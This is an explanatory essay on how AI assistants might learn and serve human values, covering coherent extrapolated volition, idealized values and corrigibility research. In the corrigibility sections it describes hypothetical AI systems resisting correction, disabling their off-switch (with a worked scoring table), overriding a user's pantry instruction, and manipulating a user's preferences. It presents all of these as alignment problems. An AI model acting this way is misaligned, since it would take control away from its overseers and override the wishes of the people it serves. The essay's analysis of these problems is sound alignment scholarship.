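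An assistant that follows good standards still has to understand the person it is helping. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a choice in three steps. A person first evaluates the options under several concepts, such as loyalty or achievement. She then trades off these evaluations as far as she can, perhaps leaving some options unranked, and then decides. A learner that kept the steps separate could record that Ruth finds Bristol better for achievement and worse for loyalty, and that she hasn't worked out how to trade one for the other. A learner that used a single score might record only that she is indifferent.

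In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) develop this into a programme they call thick models of value. They object that preferences mix values with impulse purchases, addiction and passing fashions. Someone who puts her career before her relationships shows the same preference whether she is ambitious or under pressure from her family. When developers write values down as plain text, such as a list of principles for a language model, the model has to work out what the words mean. A thick model would give values a definite structure, including the reasons behind them, so that a system could apply them in new situations. In one of their examples, an assistant learns that a user asking about health means vitality and joy, not the longest possible life.

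Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the programme is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations. There does seem to be a gap for it to fill. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute. They found the papers through citations of four influential publications, including several of the best-known papers on RLHF, so the sample probably leans towards preference-based methods.

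### When the standards conflict

Norms conflict, as motives do. A good assistant should respect a person's autonomy, but it may also put her deeper values ahead of her immediate requests. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to refuse her fast food and later orders some anyway. Respecting her autonomy would then mean filling the order, and putting her deeper values first would mean refusing it. A rule about which comes first would be another norm that somebody had to choose. Having fewer norms doesn't solve the problem. A commenter on the self-unalignment essay proposed that a system should do what people say and cause no damage, and another replied that people already disagree about whether some kinds of surgery damage a body or improve it.

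Richer models face a similar difficulty. Edelman and colleagues want them to separate values that most people would recognise as legitimate from mere tastes and addictions, but most people can be wrong about which values are legitimate, and their judgments change. There may be no line between ambition and social pressure. According to Kulveit, many individual preferences are largely preferences for fitting in with others. He also warns that the part of the mind that talks and gives reasons is probably the part most occupied with society's rules. A system that learned values by asking people to explain themselves might therefore learn their society's conventions and miss much of what motivates them.

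The people who agree on the norms also have unsettled values, which an AI system may have influenced. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't discuss this objection in quite this form, but they suggest that if people fail to agree, designers could use norms that people would hypothetically agree on. This helps when negotiation is slow or expensive, but not when the answer depends on which version of each person is imagined negotiating.

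Another of their replies is that people who disagree can each run their own system if it has little effect on others. That works for two neighbours, but separate assistants for Ruth's ambition and her attachment to her friends wouldn't resolve her conflict, because the two would take her to different cities and she can live in only one.

Their best reply is that people can agree on norms more easily than on a ranking of every outcome. The same seems true within one person. Ruth doesn't know where she wants to live, but she would say in March and in June, after dinner and at her desk, that she doesn't want her assistant to lie to her or send the form behind her back. Norms can rest on these steady judgements even while her other values shift, so a role-based system needs much less from her than one that maximises her utility.

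The assistant still needs something besides the norms, because they don't settle some of its choices. A rule against manipulation forbids it to hide the Bristol salary from Ruth, but the rule doesn't determine whether it should mention the salary at breakfast, when she tends to think about her career, or in the evening, when she has just come home from seeing her friends.

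## Extrapolated values and corrigibility

Ruth's assistant could decide when to mention the salary without treating her present preferences as final. It could serve her extrapolated values by working out what she would want it to do if she had thought the matter through. Or it could act corrigibly by picking a time, telling her what it is doing and making it easy for her to change the arrangement.

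### What Fred would want if he knew

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) starts with a man called Fred who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not help him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, because he would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was.

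Extrapolation corrects Fred's mistaken prediction. It would also give option X to the person who underestimated that option, even though she usually picks Y.

Yudkowsky proposed this as the goal for a superintelligent AI acting for all of humanity. The system would start from a detailed model of each person's mind, perhaps a complete readout of the brain. It would then predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed together instead of alone.

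The system would also estimate how much to trust each prediction. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are, "muddle" for how much they contradict each other, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain them to the person today. The system would act only where many people's extrapolated wishes agreed, giving more weight to strong and settled ones. It would need less agreement to prevent an outcome than to cause one. Where it couldn't predict what people would decide, it would leave their options open. If the whole calculation was too chaotic, it would call a programmer or shut down.

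The system would use a model of the mind as well as behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not apply to it directly. But it would still need normative assumptions, as another of Yudkowsky's examples shows. Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect other people, but the system finds that he simply hates Steve. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by what he had planned. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

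Few people would disagree, but Fred has not made a factual mistake about Steve. The system has favored Fred's wish to be free of hatred over the hatred itself. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, suspects that extrapolation seems appealing partly because people confuse settling this kind of conflict with correcting a false belief. Correcting a false belief serves a goal that someone already has. Extrapolating a real person's values mostly involves settling conflicts between her goals, and more facts may not settle them.

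### Whether reflection leads to one answer

A system can use extrapolation to decide what to do only if a person's reflection would reach much the same result from different starting points and when considering things in different orders. This is a reasonable assumption about facts, since someone who revises her probabilities by Bayes' rule reaches the same conclusion whatever order the evidence arrives in. People often don't reason that way, but a system can correct them because there is a right answer about where the diamond is.

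Values may not work like this. Suppose Ruth gives her career a weight w of 0.5 and her friends the rest. Reading a book about a life's work moves w halfway to 1, and reading a book about old friendships moves it halfway to 0.

career book, then friendship book: 0.5 → 0.75 → 0.375

friendship book, then career book: 0.5 → 0.25 → 0.625

In an earlier example, Bristol scored 10 for career and 2 for friends, while Leeds scored 3 and 9, so the two cities tie when w is 0.5. Ruth prefers Leeds after the first sequence and Bristol after the second, though she reads the same two books in both. If she keeps alternating between the books and each affects her as strongly as before, w eventually alternates between a third and two thirds, and her answer depends on when the system stops the simulation. If the books affected her less each time, she would eventually settle, but where she settled could still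 depend on which she read first.

Real people may be more stable than this, and nobody can yet run the procedure to find out. Carlsmith observes that people do form their values this way in ordinary life. Someone might meet a partner who loves the Stoics, move to another state with her and take up her books and her friends' politics. Yudkowsky accepts that small accidents could affect the outcome and that different versions of the procedure might lead to different stable results. He doesn't mind as long as people end up somewhere good to live. But judging whether a result is good requires a standard, which the procedure was supposed to supply.

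### Whether the result is still the person's own

Extrapolation also has to preserve whatever makes a person's values her own. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself that has full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. The patterns aren't conscious, and it can only explain their appeal by saying they are a bit like happiness. The ordinary Carlsmith would prefer a world of puppies playing in the grass. He would agree with the enormous version if he went through the process that created it, but he would also agree with the results of a process that brainwashed him.

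If a robot had "maximise paperclips" written in its code, its designers could make it cleverer and then easily check the code to see whether it still had that goal. People have no such record of their goals. If Charlie Steiner is right that no single description of a person's wants is privileged, an extrapolation of that person's values can't be checked against what they wanted all along.

Designers therefore need another way to tell good reflection from bad. Giving the person full information would let designers choose a procedure using facts alone, but it may not be enough. Ruth could know everything about both cities and still not know how to weigh her friends against her work.

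They might instead use the procedure that she now prefers. But she may be as divided about how to reflect as she is about where to live, and the method she prefers could also be a mistake. This choice also lets her wishes about her desires override those desires. Carlsmith asks why, when someone wants a colleague to fail but wishes she didn't want that, the second wish should automatically win, since both belong to her.

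The remaining possibility is to use the procedure that her idealised self would choose, but this is circular, and too many procedures would be chosen by the idealised self they produce. Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that contains no falsehoods and turns altruists into egoists. Its readers come to believe that it showed them the truth, so they would approve of reading it. Such approval may show only that the process is good at persuading people.

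### Acting only where reflections agree

One reply is to extrapolate a person's values in many ways and act only on what the results have in common. Carlsmith thinks his possible idealised selves might disagree about a lot, but that hardly any would want to spend their lives eating bricks. So he can call brick-eating a mistake for him without deciding which of those selves has the final say.

Suppose a system simulates Ruth reading, talking and thinking in 100 different orders. In 99 simulations she is glad that it corrected her figure for the rent, and in 56 she wants to move to Bristol. A system that acts only when at least 90 simulations agree will correct the figure and leave the decision about moving to her. If in 40 simulations she bitterly regrets selling her flat in Leeds, a system with a lower threshold for objections might warn her before she sells it.

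Yudkowsky is similarly cautious. If people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand, he thinks the system should not encourage people to fill their lives with it. But he thinks it probably should stop them from destroying existing cheesecakes.

This approach handles predictive mistakes well but gives little guidance where values are unsettled. Waiting can also decide a question by default. If applications for the Bristol job close on Friday and the system is still waiting for Ruth's simulated selves to agree, it has in effect chosen Leeds. Designers must decide which orders of reflection to simulate and how much agreement to require, and 56 could become 80 if they included more books about work.

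One could argue that a person loses nothing by betting that reflection converges, because if it doesn't, all the outcomes are equally good. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay replied that this holds only for someone whose values are still largely open. A person with firm convictions could lose something she thinks worth defending and get the partly arbitrary result of a procedure instead.

### Letting people do the reflecting

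Carlsmith concludes that people cannot forever try to match the selves they would become under ideal conditions. At some point they have to decide what to care about, and that decision helps make them who they are. He still finds it useful to imagine wiser versions of himself, but he treats them as advisers he can ignore.

An assistant could follow this advice by telling Ruth that most of its simulations of her ended in Bristol, and then leaving her to think. Her conclusion would still depend on the order in which she considered things, but she could object along the way, which she couldn't do if the assistant simply acted on the simulated outcome. Even Yudkowsky, who wants a powerful system to look much further ahead, thinks that a person helping a friend should stop where the friend would no longer readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept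 his decision.

People who reflect for themselves will do so slowly and will make some of the mistakes that extrapolation was meant to remove. The system must therefore avoid irreversible actions in the meantime and let people modify it when they change their minds.

### Why a roughly corrigible system might improve

Researchers use "corrigible" in a narrow sense and a broad one. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a system is corrigible in the narrow sense if it cooperates when its developers or users intervene to correct it. In the broad sense, the system also helps keep them informed and in control.

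Paul Christiano uses the broad sense in *Corrigibility* (2017). He wants systems that help him find out whether he built the right AI, fix his mistakes, clarify his preferences and stay in control of his resources. He argues that a system which serves its overseer's short-term preferences will do these things, because she wants them done. When she presses the off button, it turns off because she prefers that. It doesn't first have to treat her action as evidence about her deeper goals, as the machine in the off-switch game does.

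According to the argument for self-correction, a system that knows only roughly what its overseer wants can still know that she would like it to understand her better. It will therefore help her improve it, and if it designs a successor, it will try to make one that follows her preferences more closely. Small errors then shrink over time. Christiano calls this a broad basin of attraction, meaning that systems that start anywhere near corrigibility tend to move towards it.

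He contrasts this with a system that learns its overseer's values and then pursues them as its own. If it learns a slightly distorted version, it will want successors that share the distortion. It may cooperate with her while that serves its goals, but once it understands that she would change those goals, her corrections become an obstacle. Christiano thinks assistance games carry the same risk when the machine's model of people is wrong, as he expects it always will be.

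The argument requires a system that starts out close enough to corrigible. Christiano thinks this is a modest requirement, because a system doesn't need an accurate model of a person to predict that she doesn't want it to lie to her. He accepts that a system which learned to be corrigible could still fail in situations unlike its training. He also calls his argument informal, and gave about a 50 per cent chance that there is a clean concept of corrigibility, one that researchers could state in advance and use to analyse AI systems.

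### Whether human values correct themselves too

In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), Wei Dai points out that the overseer may be wrong about her own values. She may give too much weight to a current ideology, avoid arguments against her moral beliefs, or reward people who sound certain. She may also make innocent mistakes about new experiences that AI makes possible. A corrigible system will become better at serving her values, including the distorted ones.

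Suppose a system's estimate of what a person wants is 8 units away from her present view, and each round of correction halves the gap. After five rounds the gap is 0.25. But if her present view is 6 units away from what she would endorse after careful thought, the system ends up about 6 units away from that too. More rounds won't help unless her view improves.

Dai concludes that corrigibility is safe only if human values have a basin of attraction too, so that people who start with distorted values tend to correct them. But if human values do have one, a system that learned a slightly wrong version of them might also recover, and corrigibility would lose much of its advantage over learning values directly.

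A commenter replied that corrigibility has the advantage of not making errors permanent. A value learner might lock in its best guess, whereas a corrigible system leaves the question open. Dai answered that people can lock in bad values themselves, and that a value learner might even be safer in this respect if researchers could inspect what it had learned about how people want their values to change. That would help only if somebody acted on the warning, which would require a system that people can still correct.

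Another commenter suggested that a good value learner would resemble a corrigible system anyway, because it would keep looking for errors in its own reasoning, as people do when they think about ethics. On this view the basin is wide in some directions and narrow in others, and people have to be careful to stay inside it. Dai doubts they will be careful. He estimated that the equivalent of three people worked full time on these questions in relation to AI, and he considered that estimate generous.

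There could also be several stable outcomes. A third commenter asks whether a series of changes, each of which seems reasonable to people at the time, could lead to a society in which everybody is content to have an electrode stimulating the brain's pleasure centre. Nobody in that society would issue a correction. This again raises the question of whether reflection converges, except that real people would live through the process instead of an AI system simulating it.

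### Corrigibility as the only goal

Most proposals treat corrigibility as a limit on a system that also has other goals. In *0. CAST* (2024), Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that this is unsafe because any other goal gives the system a reason to resist correction. For example, a system whose goal is to cure cancer will cure less of it if someone switches it off. Harms proposes that corrigibility should be the system's only goal, and that the system should do useful work only because the people in charge ask it to. He also disagrees with Christiano's claim that corrigibility will emerge from training a system to satisfy people's short-term preferences.

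Potham and Harms (2025) give two examples of this in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*. A person tells a system to throw away all the food in her pantry, and it gives the unexpired tins to a food bank. They count this as a failure because the system has pursued something other than her ability to direct it. They also count refusing to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust as a failure.

That second verdict shows how much the proposal depends on who is in charge. Harms warns that such systems would be extremely vulnerable to misuse, and Potham and Harms add that designers should forbid some harmful actions no matter what the person orders. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible system, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which also follows malicious orders. It says that building a corrigible system that keeps ethical limits on misuse is an unsolved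 problem.

Harms told Rob Wiblin in an October 2025 interview that essentially no experiments had tested the proposal. In later notes on his work, he wrote that his attempt to define corrigibility mathematically "failed catastrophically" and that the basin metaphor was flawed. A reviewer of the essay thought the metaphor still pointed to a real advantage, though a weaker and less reliable one.

### When the correction is a mistake

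A person who corrects a system has to predict what the correction will do. Suppose each correction makes the system either one unit better or one unit worse, and 60 per cent make it better. The average gain is 0.2 units per correction, or 0.6 if she notices the bad corrections and reverses them. But if false expectations reduce the share of improvements to 40 per cent and she never notices the bad corrections, the system gets worse by an average of 0.2 units per correction.

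Corrigibility therefore works best against mistakes that show up quickly. Ruth might tell her assistant never to mention Bristol again because she expects to stop thinking about the job. If she broods about it instead, she can withdraw the instruction. But the assistant can't ask whether the instruction is working without breaking it, so she has to notice the problem herself. Potham and Harms want systems to ask for guidance before any irreversible or ambiguous decision, which would help if the assistant told Ruth, before accepting the instruction, that it couldn't check on it later.

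*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that being corrigible and being beneficial on balance are logically independent. Its proposed design secures both, assuming the system's overseers are reasonably vigilant. Vigilance protects well against a system that hides its errors, but less well against an overseer's own false forecast, because evidence against the forecast may never appear.

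### When the system has shaped the person

A system can obey every correction and still affect which corrections people want to make. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) shows why this is hard to prevent. It gives a method for converting a goal into one that gives the system no reason to resist correction, without making the system perform worse when nobody corrects it.

Suppose that finishing a task is worth 10 to a system and being stopped is worth 0. There is a 60 per cent chance that someone will try to stop it. The system can ignore such a request without losing any value, or disable the switch and lose 1. The new goal scores each action as if the system would ignore any correction, then adds a small bonus, here 0.1, for accepting corrections.

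| Action | Score under the original goal | Score under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task and ignore stop requests | 10 | 10 |
| Do the task and obey stop requests | 4 | 10.1 |
| Disable the switch and ignore stop requests | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the switch and obey stop requests | 9 | 9.1 |

The system ignores requests to stop under the original goal, but under the new one it does the task and obeys them, because being stopped no longer lowers its score. Hudson proves a general version of this result and reports that systems learned such goals in two small grid-world experiments. The method doesn't discourage the system from blocking corrections in ways that don't lower its score, so designers have to make sure that interfering with the official correction channel does lower it.

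Apart from accepting corrections, the new goal favours the same actions as the old one. If an assistant's original goal was to keep Ruth satisfied, and the easiest way to do that was to talk her out of wanting the job, the converted assistant will still do so. It will stop if she objects, but once she has been persuaded she may not want to. Harms regards manipulation as the hard part of corrigibility. To avoid it, a system needs some account of which influences are acceptable, and it can't get one from the ratings and behaviour it sees.

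### When one person gives conflicting corrections

Suppose Ruth tells her assistant at breakfast to remind her about the application every evening, then tells it at ten that night to stop. Both instructions come from the person entitled to correct it. Potham and Harms plan to test whether a system gives priority to a new instruction when it conflicts with an older one. This rule is simple, but it makes the assistant act on whichever motive Ruth had most recently. If she is always tired at ten, the assistant will follow what she wants when tired over what she wanted at breakfast.

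A rule that gave priority to her considered instructions would avoid this, but the assistant would then have to judge which instructions were considered. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* discusses similar conflicts between developers, operators and users, and concludes that resolving them involves choosing whose interests come first. Designers can give a developer and a user separate powers, but they can't easily do that when the conflict is between what Ruth wants in the morning and what she wants at night.

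The assistant could point out the conflict at breakfast by telling her that she cancelled the reminders the night before, and ask whether she wants a rule for such cases. This leaves the decision with her, though she may decide differently in the evening.

### Whether correction can be defined without values

Under Hudson's definition, a goal is corrigible, roughly, if the system's best actions are the same as they would be if its goal were certain never to change. This definition doesn't refer to what the person values. Designers only have to specify which signals count as proper corrections, so they can define accepting a correction without working out what people want.

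To help someone correct it, however, a system needs some idea of what matters to her. Hudson mentions a further requirement from Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, that the system keep a human informed so that she asks it to shut down whenever this would be beneficial. Hudson's method doesn't provide this and leaves it to the original goal. The system would have to decide what would be beneficial, or which of many facts she would want to know, and it can't do either without some idea of her values.

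Potham and Harms try to use reversibility instead. In one of their examples, a system finds a refrigerator door open and doesn't know whether the owner left it open on purpose. It closes the door, since she can warm the food up later but can't make spoiled food fresh again, and then tells her in case she had an urgent reason for leaving it open. The reasoning is sensible, but every action changes something permanently. Even closing the door takes a minute that can't be recovered. The system puts the food first because people usually care more about food than about a lost minute.

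Christiano would answer that a rough idea is enough. This is plausible for lies, spoiled food and disabled switches, because nearly everyone agrees about them and Ruth judges them the same way from morning to night. A system can learn these things without knowing how she weighs career against friendship. A rough idea is not enough when an action changes that weighting, because two people who agreed about all the easy cases could still disagree about whether the assistant had informed her or steered her.

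### What corrigibility gains anyway

Corrigibility still requires much less knowledge of people than extrapolation does. A system that extrapolates has to predict what values Ruth would reach through reflection, and it needs a reason to treat those values as hers. A corrigible system needs to recognise her instructions and know a few things she consistently objects to. If it gets one of these wrong, she has a chance to tell it so.

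*Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* (2024) presents corrigibility as a way to gain time while the risks from AI are acute, and leaves open whether it makes sense in the long run. That time is useful to people with unsettled values if they spend some of it thinking and don't leave the thinking to the system.

The system's lack of a stake in the answer also matters. A corrigible assistant may let Ruth withdraw her application by mistake. But if she changes her mind in the spring, it will help her apply for the next job in Bristol, whatever it has concluded about her in the meantime.
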